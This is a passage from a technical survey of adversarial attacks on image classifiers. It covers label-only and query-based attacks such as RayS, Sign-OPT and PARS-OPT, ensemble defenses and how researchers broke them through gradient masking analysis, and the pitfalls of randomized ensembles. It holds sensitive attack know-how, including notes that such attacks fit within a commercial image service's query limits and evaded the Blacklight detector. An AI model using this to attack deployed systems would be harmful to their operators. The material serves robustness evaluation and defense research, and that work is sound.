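With enough queries, Sign-OPT found smaller perturbations from labels alone than the gradient attack by Carlini and Wagner, which reached 1.51 on the same network. Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump are similar in that both multiply random vectors by one-bit answers and add up the results. *Sign-OPT* compared the two directly and found that HopSkipJump was slightly faster at first, but that the Sign-OPT attack caught up and sometimes ended with a smaller perturbation.

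### RayS

Chen and Gu (2020), in *RayS*, designed a ray search for the ℓ∞ norm that estimates no slope at all. It considers only directions in which every color value changes by the same amount, up or down. PGD's solutions under ℓ∞ mostly have this form. The attack works as follows:

1. Start with the direction that raises every value.
2. Reverse the signs in one block of the image. The first block is the whole image, and later stages use halves, quarters and so on.
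3. Query the new direction at the best distance found so far. If the label is right, discard the change.
4. If the label is wrong, bisect to find the new, shorter distance, and keep the change.
5. Continue with the next block.

Most changes fail at the third step and use only one query. The attack has no step size or noise level to set, so an evaluator cannot weaken it by choosing these badly. Reversing whole blocks moves many neighboring values together, which avoids the cancellation that makes independent random changes weak.

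Chen and Gu compared four attacks on undefended networks, with at most 10,000 queries per image.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: success | Median queries | ImageNet: success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 31.0% | 1,531 | 14.2% | 656 |
| Sign-OPT | 60.1% | 1,649 | 36.0% | 2,434 |
| HopSkipJump | 99.7% | 714 | 19.9% | 183 |
| RayS | 99.8% | 344 | 99.8% | 296 |

*ℓ∞ budgets of 0.031 for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for ImageNet.*

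The medians include only successful attacks. HopSkipJump's median of 183 queries on ImageNet therefore covers only the easiest fifth of the images. OPT and Sign-OPT were built for the ℓ2 norm, which partly explains their poor results here.

RayS also showed that robustness had been overestimated in networks that return scores. Chen and Gu ran it with up to 40,000 queries on five CIFAR-10 networks, all of which had undergone some form of adversarial training.

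| Training method | PGD, 100 steps | Square | RayS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 50.6 | 52.7 | 54.0 |
| TRADES | 56.3 | 56.1 | 57.3 |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.1 | 58.2 | 42.5 |
| Feature scattering | 70.4 | 55.3 | 44.5 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 75.3 | 69.0 | 46.9 |

*Accuracy in percent; ε = 0.031.*

On the first two networks, RayS was slightly weaker than the other attacks, as expected since it has less information. On the other three it was much stronger, and showed that these networks were less robust than the two that had looked worse. Running the gradient attack on the margin instead of the cross-entropy did not close the gap, and left 68.9% accuracy on the last network.

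Chen and Gu attribute the difference to the losses. PGD and Square use the loss or margin to evaluate an image that does not yet fool the network, but an image with a better score may be farther from fooling it. RayS compares distances to the boundary, where shorter is better by definition. The same reasoning applies to a median or CrossMax ensemble, whose scores can rise as the image moves toward misclassification.

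### Models with no gradient at all

Decision trees have no usable gradients anywhere, whereas a distilled network still has them in its logits and a voting ensemble has them in its members. A tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a pixel is brighter than some threshold, and gives the same output for all inputs with the same test results. Gradient-boosted trees add up the outputs of many such trees. The sum is a step function, so even an attacker with full access has no gradient to follow.

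Cheng and colleagues attacked two boosted-tree models with OPT, using only predicted labels. One model classified handwritten digits with 98.09% accuracy, and the other separated two kinds of particle collisions in the HIGGS physics dataset.

| HIGGS: queries | Average perturbation | Digits: queries | Average perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,229 | 0.346 | 5,125 | 0.611 |
| 11,139 | 0.218 | 11,858 | 0.558 |
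| 29,598 | 0.170 | 32,230 | 0.551 |

*Perturbations in the ℓ2 norm.*

Cheng and colleagues ran the same attack on a neural network that classified the digits with 99.5% accuracy. The average perturbation was 1.19 after about 23,000 queries and still 1.01 after 126,000. The attack fooled the tree model, which has no gradient, with a perturbation about half as large.

Chen and colleagues did a similar test with a random forest, an ensemble of trees trained on different random samples of the data. They first converted each pixel to black or white, which adds another step without a gradient. With the cutoff between black and white at 0.1 on the 0–1 scale, about 96% of the adversarial examples were within an ℓ2 distance of 3 after 1,000 queries. Much of this weakness comes from the low cutoff, since a small change can turn a black background pixel white. With the cutoff at 0.5, the median distance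 fell to 3 after 3,000 queries, and after 25,000 the attack succeeded at that distance on 99% of images. The Boundary Attack still had a median distance of 5 after 25,000 queries.

Label-only attacks do not necessarily find the smallest perturbation on such models. The attack in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) uses the structure of the trees. An input reaches one leaf (end point) in each tree, and inputs that reach the same leaves get the same output. The attack searches over combinations of leaves for the nearest one with a wrong output, and it found smaller perturbations than label-only attacks did. The distances in the table above are thus upper bounds on the smallest perturbation, and the tree models may be even more fragile than the table suggests. An attacker who knows the members of a voting ensemble could likewise do better than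 one who sees only its labels.

### What the attacks cost now

Later work has reduced the number of queries by using fewer to compare directions, searching fewer dimensions and starting from a better guess.

*ADBA* (2024) keeps RayS's blocks but drops the exact bisection. To compare two directions, it looks for any distance at which one fools the network and the other does not. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), Liu, Zhang and colleagues point out that both attacks start from a direction that raises every value equally. They derive a better first direction from the image's frequency pattern, without using a query, and then reverse signs in groups that follow this pattern. They design the attack for attackers who can make very few queries, in some cases under 100.

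Liu and colleagues also calculate that blind guessing is impractical. An attacker who picks at random whether to move each input value up or down would need about 15 trillion tries for a 50% chance of finding a direction with a cosine of just 0.1 with the true gradient of a CIFAR-10 network. Searching block by block avoids this because the attacker uses each answer to improve the last direction.

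*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compares two new attacks with 13 older ones under the ℓ2 norm. ARS-OPT adds momentum to Sign-OPT, so it estimates the slope of g slightly ahead of the current direction. PARS-OPT also uses gradients from surrogate networks to compute which way to turn the ray to bring a surrogate's boundary closer. It tests these directions on the target along with the random ones. The table gives the average perturbation for 1,000 images on Inception-v4, an undefended ImageNet network.

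| Attack | 2,000 queries | 6,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 44.53 | 17.92 | 11.65 |
| Sign-OPT | 48.23 | 14.97 | 8.79 |
| ARS-OPT | 46.60 | 15.74 | 9.30 |
| ARS-OPT, fewer dimensions | 25.02 | 6.46 | 3.92 |
| PARS-OPT, two surrogates | 9.91 | 3.62 | 3.05 |

Xu and colleagues count an attack as successful below a distance of 16.4, or a typical change of about 8/255 per color value. Sign-OPT's average distance was below 16.4 after 6,000 queries, and PARS-OPT's was after 2,000. Momentum alone did not help on this network, but it reduced the average distance at 10,000 queries from 9.90 to 7.21 on a Swin Transformer, a newer type of network. The larger gains came from the surrogates and from drawing the random vectors from a space of 9,408 dimensions instead of 268,203.

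Some targets still require many queries. With 10,000 queries against CLIP, a large model trained on images and their captions, the success rate was 19.4% for Sign-OPT, 30.7% for ARS-OPT, and 78.8% for PARS-OPT with two surrogates. For someone testing an ensemble, the obvious surrogates are its members. They have ordinary gradients, and the ensemble's label shows whether a direction suggested by one member also works against the combined vote.

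These query counts matter more to an outside attacker than to an evaluator. Chen and colleagues noted in 2019 that Google's image service accepted 1,800 requests per minute. At that rate, 10,000 queries take less than six minutes, while the Boundary Attack's 1.2 million take about 11 hours. A service can also look for long series of nearly identical images and block the sender. Liu and colleagues report that Blacklight, which works this way, detected none of their attacks.

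### What a null label changes

If an ensemble can return the null label, the attacker has to decide whether that answer counts as a success.

An abstention counts as a success if the attacker only wants to prevent the correct answer. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* used this criterion in a test on Clarifai, a commercial service that recognized brands and celebrities, and accepted either a different name or "None". In the three-member example with unanimity, counting abstentions as successes makes bisection end at x = 0.2 instead of 0.6.

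If the attacker needs a wrong class, the search has to treat the null label like the correct class. It must then start from a point where all the members agree on the same wrong class, and random noise may not provide one. In the example no such point exists, because A and B are both wrong only above 0.6, while C is wrong only below −1. For real images, a photograph of another class that all the members recognize usually works.

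From there the attack proceeds as before, but along the boundary between the wrong class and the null label. This boundary is at least as far from the original as the vote's, because every member has to be wrong instead of just a majority. Chen and colleagues mention that adding an "unknown" class might stop attacks like theirs. It can make the smallest successful perturbation larger, but it does not hide the boundary. At most points on the boundary, a single member decides between the wrong class and the null label, so an attacker can still estimate the boundary's direction from random label queries.

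Under unanimity, the null label also shows the attacker where the first member switches. An attacker looking for a wrong class could use such changes to find directions in which members begin to fail. This would not help in the three-member example, because moving right only makes C more certain of the correct class.

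## Ensemble defenses that looked robust and were broken

### An ensemble of specialists

The null label was central to an early ensemble defense. Abbasi and Gagné (2017), in *Robustness to Adversarial Examples through an Ensemble of Specialists*, noticed that adversarial examples made from one class of images mostly end up in a few wrong classes. A network that has never learned those wrong classes can't output them, so they trained specialists, each of which knows only some of the classes. With ten classes, the defense works like this:

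1. For each class, list the wrong classes that account for at least 80% of its adversarial examples under a one-step gradient attack.
2. Train one specialist on the listed classes and another on all the others. This gives 20 specialists, and ten of them know any given class.
3. Add a generalist that knows all ten classes. Of the 21 members, 11 now know any given class.
4. Count the votes on a new image. If all 11 members that know a class vote for it, average their probabilities. Otherwise average the probabilities of all 21.
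5. Return the null label if the highest average is below 0.5.

The cutoff of 0.5 effectively requires all 11 members that cover a class to vote for it. If only ten do, each of them gives the class a probability of at most 1. The eleventh votes for another class, so it gives this one at most 0.5, and the ten members that don't cover the class give it 0. The average is then at most 10.5/21, or 0.5.

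Abbasi and Gagné made adversarial examples on a separate network and ran the ensemble on them. The ensemble gave most of the examples it misclassified a confidence below 0.5, so it would have rejected them. But they tested only transfer attacks and never attacked the ensemble directly. An attacker who tried to differentiate through its output would have got no useful gradient, because the vote in the fourth step is flat.

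He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, avoided the vote by attacking the members directly. For each image x they picked a random wrong class t and minimized

‖x′ − x‖² + c · Σⱼ J(zⱼ(x′), t).

The sum covers every member that can output class t. J is a penalty that falls as a member's logits zⱼ move toward t, and the constant c sets the balance between making the members predict t and keeping the perturbation small. The sum is smooth, and minimizing it pushes all these members toward the same wrong class.

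The attack by He and colleagues succeeded on every handwritten digit they tried, and all the ensemble members that knew the target class voted for it. Because the attack had no fixed budget, the size of the perturbation matters more than the 100% success rate. The average ℓ2 distance was 2.50, equivalent to turning about six of a digit's 784 pixels from black to white, and 81% more than a single network needed. The single-network figure seems to come from an untargeted attack, which is easier because it may end in any wrong class, so the ensemble's real advantage was probably smaller. They did not attack the CIFAR-10 version because it was too inaccurate to be confident even on clean images.

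The specialists were supposed to help especially with the most common confusions, but when the random target was a class that the original was often mistaken for, the average distance was only 1.86.

A follow-up to the defense, *Toward Adversarial Robustness by Diversity in an Ensemble*, argues that white-box attacks on specialists are hard because the members' gradients point toward different wrong classes. An attack on the averaged output would then combine conflicting perturbations and leave the members in disagreement. The paper reports that white-box attacks succeed much less often against specialists than against an ensemble of ordinary networks. The argument applies to an attacker who lowers the probability of the correct class without choosing which wrong class each member predicts. It is weaker against the attack of He and colleagues, which gives all the members the same target.

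### Rejecting images on which the members disagree

He et al. also attacked feature squeezing, a defense by Xu, Evans and Qi that applies an agreement threshold to a single network. The network classifies the original image, a copy with fewer color levels and a copy smoothed with a median filter. If any two of the three outputs differ by more than a threshold, the defense rejects the image. Xu, Evans and Qi had reported 99.74% accuracy at telling clean images from adversarial ones, but those adversarial images came from an attacker who didn't know about the defense.

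Reducing the number of color levels makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, just as rounding does. He and colleagues left the copy with reduced color levels out of the gradient, ran the attack through the other two and kept only images that fooled the complete defense. They succeeded on every image in both datasets. The average distance from the original was 4.76 for digits and 0.60 for CIFAR-10, compared with 1.38 and 0.21 for undefended networks. Attacks on the defense had to change images considerably more, especially digits, where a distance of 4.76 is equivalent to inverting about 23 pixels.

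On CIFAR-10, fooling a network that saw only the copy with fewer color levels had taken an average distance of 0.945, more than fooling the whole defense. The attack on that network must have missed smaller perturbations, because any image that fools all three outputs also fools the one for reduced colors.

He et al. then built their own ensemble from three published detectors of adversarial examples, which rejects an image if any detector flags it. The combined score is the maximum of the three detectors' scores, so at each step the attacker gets the gradient of only one detector. An ordinary gradient attack still succeeded. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between the adversarial and original images rose from 0.11 without detectors to 0.18 with all three.

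The detectors' weaknesses overlapped heavily. Of the adversarial examples made against the detector of Gong and colleagues, 96% also fooled the one by Feinman and colleagues, as did 92% of those made against the detector of Metzen and colleagues. Adding Feinman's detector to either of the others therefore gave the attacker little extra work. Only 21% and 18% of the examples made against Feinman's detector fooled the other two.

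### Error-correcting codes

Verma and Swami's ensemble gives each member a different task. Each class has a binary codeword with one digit per member. Each member learns to output its digit, and the ensemble returns the class whose codeword is closest to the outputs. If every pair of codewords differs in at least five places, the ensemble can tolerate two wrong digits. Verma and Swami expected that adversarial examples would not transfer between members with such different tasks, and reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. They misread the ensemble's accuracy curve as evidence against masking.

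Tramèr and colleagues traced the blocked gradient to the implementation, not the decoding rule. The members output continuous values between 0 and 1, so the distance to each codeword changes smoothly. Those values come from passing each member's score z through a sigmoid function, s = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The program then takes a logarithm, applies a softmax and takes another logarithm to compute the cross-entropy. With the usual 32-bit numbers, s rounds to exactly 1 once z reaches about 17, and its derivative s(1 − s) becomes 0. Near s = 0, the logarithm is very steep. Tramèr and colleagues compare this to computing log(exp(y)), which equals y mathematically but makes gradients unstable on a computer.

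The attackers removed the sigmoids and the extra logarithm and replaced the cross-entropy with a hinge loss, which depends directly on the margin. PGD then cut accuracy to less than 20%. To get it below 5%, they targeted each of the nine wrong classes from five random starting points and counted a success if any step fooled the ensemble. They didn't need to use queries instead of gradients, because the members' gradients were usable once the unstable operations were gone.

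### EMPIR, a vote at mixed precision

EMPIR, by Sen and colleagues, takes a majority vote of three networks. One has ordinary precision, and the other two use 2 bits for the values passed between layers. Of those two, one stores its weights in 4 bits and the other in 2. The rounding creates flat steps inside both low-precision networks, in addition to the flat vote at the end. Sen and colleagues reported that 13.5% of CIFAR-10 images were still classified correctly after 40 iterations of PGD at a budget of 0.1.

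Their code already included an approximate gradient for the rounding. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three members' probabilities and ran 100 iterations of PGD on the average, which reduced accuracy to 1.5% at a budget of 0.031. A larger budget can't raise robust accuracy, so it is also at most 1.5% at the original budget of 0.1.

Tramèr and colleagues expected to need a better loss, because raising the average doesn't always bring the attacker closer to changing the vote. They tried the average first because it was simple, and it worked. They did not measure how much of the original 13.5% was due to the vote and how much to the small number of iterations.

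### Averaged probabilities can mask gradients too

An ensemble can mask its gradient even if its combination rule is smooth. Pang and colleagues (2019) averaged the probabilities of several networks and trained them to disagree about the wrong classes. The training objective rewards an average that spreads its probability over many classes, and members whose vectors of wrong-class probabilities point in different directions. Pang and colleagues reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 0.01.

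Tramèr and colleagues saw nothing in the design that should stop a gradient attack, and suspected that the original ten iterations were too few. Making the steps three times as large cut accuracy to 26%. Accuracy fell to 20% with 50 iterations, 10% with 250, and 7% with three attempts per image. They then used the attack of Brendel and Bethge. Like the Boundary Attack, it starts from a misclassified image and follows the boundary toward the original, but it uses gradients. This attack cut accuracy to 5%, and to 0% when repeated.

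In *MORA*, Yu, Gao and Xu (2022) studied the effect of the combination rule. They took networks from several published defenses and combined the same members by averaging probabilities, by voting and by summing logits. Their attack, also called MORA, uses the members' logits directly. At every step it adjusts the weights of the members' gradients, favoring members that are easier to use against the ensemble. For voting, it replaces each member's hard choice with a softmax of its logits divided by 0.1, which is close to a vote but has a gradient.

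The table compares the three rules for two ensembles with three members each. The first uses the training method of Pang and colleagues. The second combines ordinary adversarial training with DVERGE, which trains each member on adversarial examples made against the others.

| Members and budget | Combination rule | Initial evaluation | AutoAttack | MORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, 0.01 | Averaged probabilities | 29.12 | 0.98 | 0.34 |
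| | Vote | 41.62 | 6.13 | 0.29 |
| | Summed logits | 3.44 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| DVERGE with adversarial training, 0.03 | Averaged probabilities | 45.09 | 42.70 | 42.65 |
| | Vote | 59.13 | 39.97 | 38.24 |
| | Summed logits | 44.83 | 42.70 | 42.63 |

*CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent. The 48.4% above comes from a different evaluation of the first defense.*

The robust accuracy of Pang and colleagues' ensemble members initially appeared to range from 3% to 42%, depending on the rule used to combine their outputs, but it was actually below 0.4% for all three rules. The low initial figure for summed logits shows that the members were fragile. Averaging their probabilities made them look more robust because very confident members contribute almost nothing to the gradient.

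The second ensemble has some real robustness, and the initial evaluation ranked the three rules in the wrong order. Voting looked 14 points more robust than the other two, but under MORA it was more than four points less robust. Yu and colleagues found voting the least robust rule for most of the defenses they tested. This surprised them, because an attacker has to fool about half of the members to change a vote. With eight members, fooling two was usually enough to change the sum of the logits, and fooling three was usually enough to change the average of the probabilities.

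Summing logits doesn't guarantee a reliable evaluation either. Some defenses train the members to have gradients in different directions, so the sum of the gradients can be small or misleading. With its logits summed, an eight-member GAL ensemble kept 53.7% accuracy under PGD, but 30.9% under AutoAttack and 30.7% under MORA. When the same members voted, accuracy was 31.4% under AutoAttack and 20.2% under MORA. AutoAttack includes Square, a query attack, so in this case attacking a softened copy of the vote was more effective than a set of attacks that could query the real vote.

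### The robustness reported for CrossMax

CrossMax was one part of a larger defense by Fort and Lakshminarayanan. It combines the members' scores by making two subtractions and then taking the median or k-th highest score. The defense makes four copies of each image at resolutions from 32 by 32 down to 4 by 4 pixels, adds noise, small shifts and changes in contrast and color, and gives all four copies to one network at once. This idea comes from the human eye, which constantly makes small movements and sees objects at varying sharpness. CrossMax combines predictions from the network's layers into a self-ensemble, and the strongest version also uses CrossMax to combine three self-ensembles.

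| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Four resolutions only | 41.4 | 25.0 |
| Self-ensemble | 53.1 | 46.3 |
| Three self-ensembles | 71.9 | 48.2 |
| Best published model at the time | 73.7 | 42.7 |

*Reported robust accuracy in percent at 8/255. CIFAR-100 is a similar dataset with 100 classes. The first three rows had no adversarial training.*

Without adversarial training, the defense's reported results nearly matched those of the best model on CIFAR-10 and beat those of the best on CIFAR-100. Light adversarial training raised the reported figures to 78.1% on CIFAR-10 and 51.3% on CIFAR-100.

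The final evaluation used AutoAttack's option for randomized models, which runs only its two gradient attacks. Fort and Lakshminarayanan used all four standard attacks during development. For the strongest CIFAR-100 version, they list accuracies of 40.6% and 37.3% under the two individual attacks, both well below the headline 48.2%. The headline figure is probably higher because it comes from classifying the attacked images again with new random choices, which undo some of the attacks.

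A separate experiment compared three aggregation rules on ten ordinary networks. A plain median of their logits fell to about 0% accuracy at 8/255 under two gradient attacks, as did a mean. The median passes on only one member's gradient per class, but this did not protect an ensemble of fragile networks. Only CrossMax kept some measured accuracy, even at 10/255.

### Was the ablation evidence against masking?

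In an ablation, Fort and Lakshminarayanan removed parts of a CIFAR-100 self-ensemble to find out what each contributed. The ensemble had received light adversarial training and used the second-highest score for each class.

| Subtractions before the final step | Second-highest score | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9 | 40.6 |
| Each member's highest score | 46.9 | 48.4 |
| Each class's highest score | 1.6 | 0.0 |
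| Both, in CrossMax's order | 57.8 | 39.1 |
| Both, in reverse order | 0.0 | 0.0 |

*Measured robust accuracy in percent.*

They argue against accidental masking by citing the row for CrossMax's order, where using a mean lowered accuracy from 57.8% to 39.1% but did not eliminate it.

This test has a problem beyond keeping the subtractions, since a mean without either one still left 40.6% accuracy. Every row also kept the rest of the defense, including the random changes to the image, which can mask gradients by themselves, and the adversarial training, which may have added some real robustness. Either could keep measured accuracy near 40% whatever the combination rule. One would also expect the drop of almost 19 points if the second-highest score hid adversarial examples from the attack.

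The ablation attacks each version separately, so it can't show whether a rule removes adversarial examples or only makes them harder to find. A better test is to check whether images that fool the version with the mean also fool CrossMax. If they do, CrossMax didn't remove those adversarial examples.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also proposed that a model will be robust if its adversarial changes make sense to people. When they started from a plain gray image and followed their model's gradient toward a class such as "apple", the result looked like an apple to people, whereas ordinary networks produce patterns that look like noise. Robust networks often have gradients that make sense to people, but networks can have them without being robust.

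### Breaking CrossMax through a mean

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, the first version of a paper they later corrected and renamed, tested the version of the defense whose code was public. It uses a single self-ensemble for each dataset and is weaker than the combination of three behind the 72% claim. Under the original evaluation, its robust accuracy was 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100.

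They began with two checks for masking. First they plotted the loss over a two-dimensional slice around an image, with one direction leading to a known adversarial example and the other a random perpendicular. The surface was covered in spikes, with many local minima where an attack could get stuck. Averaging the loss over many random runs gave a more stable overall shape, although small spikes remained.

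The original attack passed the second check, the unit test with planted adversarial examples, on only 60% of images. For this test, Zhang and colleagues reduced the model to two classes and always attacked from the first to the second. The planted examples must be rare enough that random guessing won't find them, or a useless attack would pass. The low pass rate meant the reported robustness was unreliable, even before anyone had built a better attack.

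Zhang and colleagues then made a copy of the defense with a mean in place of CrossMax, ran PGD on the copy and tested the resulting images on the original defense. The table shows how accuracy fell as they strengthened the attack.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack, as in the original evaluation | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD on the real defense, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
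| PGD on the copy with a mean | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| The same, averaged over random choices | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| With more steps and a hinge loss | about 11 | about 14 |

*Accuracy in percent on 100 test images at 8/255. The last row is from the corrected version.*

The fourth row is the test that the ablation lacked, and it shows that the direct attack missed adversarial examples. Removing CrossMax from the gradient lowered accuracy by 21 points on CIFAR-10 and 12 on CIFAR-100, and averaging over the randomness lowered it by another 5 and 3. These figures depend on the order of the steps, but they suggest that the combination rule was the larger obstacle. All the attacks were gradient attacks rather than query attacks.

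Schlarmann, Croce and Hein independently described a similar attack in a public comment on the original paper's review page. Schlarmann later became an author of the corrected version.

### The budget error and Fort's reply

The first version of the paper reported much lower accuracies, 3.5% on CIFAR-10 and 0.3% on CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues got these results by taking the images made on the copy of the defense that used a mean, running extra PGD steps on the real defense, and repeating this over several rounds. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that these rounds exceeded the perturbation budget.

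Within each round, the code kept every color value within 8 steps of where the round began. But each new round treated the previous round's result as the original image. A value that started at 120 could reach 128 in the first round, 136 in the second and 144 in the third. The largest change Fort measured was 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. With the default of 20 rounds, the change could reach 160/255, which is more than enough to turn any image uniform gray. Near-zero accuracy under changes that large therefore does not measure robustness at 8/255.

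Fort found the error while trying to reproduce the attack and wrote to the authors. Jie Zhang confirmed it on December 10, 2024, and Florian Tramèr acknowledged it publicly two days later. The corrected paper credits Fort and reports about 11% and 14%. The 27.5% and 19.5% from the earlier stages did not change, so the finding that CrossMax masks gradients does not depend on the bug.

Fort also ran adaptive attacks within the correct budget on a stronger self-ensemble, which used all 54 layers of its network, and got a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100. This doesn't contradict the 14% that Zhang and colleagues reported, because the models and attacks were different. Both figures are only upper bounds on robust accuracy. Fort concludes that the defense has some weakness but keeps "non-trivial" robustness. An accuracy only slightly above 20% would be less than half of the 48% in the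 original paper.

It is unclear how much of this is real robustness. A classifier that always gave the same answer would score 10% on CIFAR-10 under any attack, so 11% there shows almost no robustness. The same classifier would score 1% on CIFAR-100, so 14% there is clearly above the baseline. However, the 14% figure comes from only 100 test images and has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

Fort also questions what counts as a failure, because some successful attacks within the budget seemed to change what people saw too. At a lecture in Lausanne, Fort showed the audience an attacked picture of a house and an attacked picture of the sea, along with a short list of possible classes. Like the model, most people chose "road" for the first and "mountain" for the second. Robust accuracy is calculated as if a change of 8/255 never alters the correct class, so it is too strict if such a change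 sometimes does. But CIFAR images are tiny and blurry, and two chosen examples with a restricted list of answers can't show how often this happens. Fort's objection would also apply to every other defense measured at this budget.

### Why surrogates worked so well

The decisive attack in each of these cases used more than queries. The attackers usually left the obstructive step out of the gradient calculation, ran an ordinary gradient attack on the resulting surrogate and checked the result on the real defense. That check uses the defense's output, as a query attack does, but the search direction comes from the surrogate's gradient.

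Tramèr and colleagues explain why transfer attacks can be strong despite their reputation for weakness. Two networks trained separately can have very different internal representations, even if they share the same design, and many adversarial examples for one fail on the other. But transfer can be strong if the attacker can turn the defended model into a nearly identical one that is easier to attack. An ensemble with a masking rule makes this easy, because the attacker can keep every member unchanged and replace only the last step.

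The approach also takes little computation. The attack on EMPIR took 100 gradient steps per image, while a full run of SPSA with its original settings takes about 1.6 million queries. An evaluator with access to the ensemble's members therefore has little reason to start with finite differences. In some settings, MORA needed at most 31 steps to match AutoAttack's gradient methods at 500.

Query attacks might also have worked on these ensembles. HopSkipJump succeeded against a majority vote using labels alone, and Tramèr and colleagues recommend score-based and label-only attacks when a loss is hard to differentiate. Query attacks are also useful when an attack on a surrogate stops making progress, because the surrogate may classify the remaining images differently from the real rule. An attacker who can't obtain the member models may have to either query the ensemble or train a substitute.

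## Why surviving a query attack does not prove robustness

A query attack never uses the model's gradient, but it can still miss adversarial examples that gradient masking hides from PGD. On a digit network with masked gradients, for example, the Bandits attack missed many of the adversarial examples that Square found. Query attacks can fail because random outputs make comparisons between queries unreliable, because the output is so flat that no query returns a signal, or because the attacker runs out of queries before the search converges. These problems have different remedies, so an evaluator needs to know which one has occurred.

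### How random outputs spoil a comparison

Some ensembles pick one member at random for each query and return only that member's output. Suppose the three members on a line are used this way, each picked with probability one third. At x = 0 their margins are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5. At x = 0.01 they are 0.38, 0.59 and 0.505. The average margin has fallen by about 0.008, so the step helped the attacker.

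The attacker, however, sees one margin from each point, and there are nine equally likely pairs. The second margin is lower than the first in five of them after a step in the right direction, and in four after a step in the wrong direction, to x = −0.01. A search that keeps every apparent improvement therefore keeps 56% of good steps and 44% of bad ones.

Repeating each query and averaging the answers helps, but slowly. The difference between two answers has a standard deviation of 0.12, about 14 times the change the attacker wants to detect. Averaging n answers at each point divides this noise by √n. The attacker needs about 800 answers per point, or 1,600 queries for one comparison, to reduce the noise to half the change. Averaging 20 answers, as Croce and Hein did when they adapted Square to randomized models, raises the chance of a correct decision only from 56% to about 62%. A larger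 step helps more. The average margin falls by 0.42 between x = 0 and x = 0.5, and about seven answers per point are enough.

Randomness can also end an attack too early. At x = 0.3 only member A is wrong, so one query in three returns the wrong label. An attack that stops at the first wrong label would report success there, but the next query would return the correct label two times out of three.

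### A random choice among three networks

In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) measured this effect on networks with no defense. They attacked a single ResNet-18, a common image network, and then an ensemble that picked one of three ResNet-18s at random for each query.

| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD | Square | PGD with finite differences |
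|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| One of three, picked at random | 2 | 76 | 66 |

*Accuracy in percent on 500 images.*

The random choice stopped most of the query attacks but hardly affected PGD. PGD succeeded even without averaging over the random choice, because the three networks have the same design and PGD found images that fooled all of them. Anyone who had run only query attacks would have concluded that the three fragile networks had at least 66% robust accuracy.

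The main experiment combined this randomness with gradient masking. Boytsov and colleagues put a small denoising network in front of a classifier, froze the classifier, and trained the denoising network on adversarial examples with a tiny learning rate for at most one pass through the data. The trained network returned almost the same image it received. It masked the gradient almost completely, even though it contained no rounding or other step without a derivative and had a shortcut connection, which normally helps gradients pass through.

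The attack tries to get around the front end by making adversarial examples on the classifier alone and giving them to the complete model. The table shows the results for classifiers with light adversarial training, at a budget of 2/255.

| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | No attack | Gradient attacks | Gradient attacks and Square | Examples made without the front end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 95.2 | 92.4 | 41.0 | 15.2 |
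| One of three, picked at random | 94.4 | 92.4 | 90.8 | 18.2 |

*Accuracy in percent on 500 images. The gradient attacks on the single model are those of AutoAttack. Those on the ensemble are its two APGD attacks, one of them averaged over the random choice.*

With one model, Square did far better than the gradient attacks, which is one of the five signs of masking. With three models and a random choice, Square lowered accuracy by less than two points, so this sign nearly disappeared. The front end blocked the gradient attacks and the random choice blocked the query attack, but more than 80% of the images were still vulnerable to an attacker who left out the front end. The 90.8% accuracy would have beaten every CIFAR-10 model on the public AutoAttack leaderboard, which does not accept randomized models.

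AutoAttack can work on random ensembles if nothing masks the members' gradients. When Boytsov and colleagues combined three adversarially trained networks of different designs without front ends, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to between 29% and 47%, slightly below the members' average when each was attacked separately with PGD. Ordinary PGD on the same ensemble left accuracy at about 65%. Members of different designs share fewer adversarial examples, so it matters more that an attack averages over the random choice of member.

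Randomness can also get into an evaluation by accident. PyTorch models have a training mode in which dropout switches off neurons at random, and a model left in this mode behaves much like a random ensemble. The defense built around CrossMax deliberately changes its images at random, so the same noise would affect a query attack on it.

An evaluator with access to the members can remove the noise from choosing a member at random by querying every member and averaging the answers. With three members, this takes three queries per point instead of hundreds.

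### When the average leads the wrong way

An attack can go wrong even when it uses an exact average. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) studied ensembles that pick a member at random, including a design by Pinot and colleagues in which the second member learns from adversarial examples made against the first. Pinot and colleagues attacked it with PGD on the average loss. They could calculate this average exactly because there were only two members, so noise was not a problem.

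The perturbation that maximizes the average loss can differ from the one that fools the most members. Suppose the attacker can move two numbers, x₁ and x₂, from (0, 0) by a total Euclidean distance of 1. Member 1 is wrong when x₁ exceeds 0.8, member 2 is wrong when x₂ exceeds 0.8, and the ensemble answers each query with one of them, chosen at random with equal probability. Raising x₁ by 1 fools member 1, so the ensemble is wrong on half of all queries. But the gradient of the average loss weights both members equally, so PGD moves diagonally to about (0.71, 0.71), where neither member is wrong. That point has the highest average cross-entropy within the budget, so extra steps and restarts will not help. SPSA or any other query attack that follows the average loss would reach the same point.

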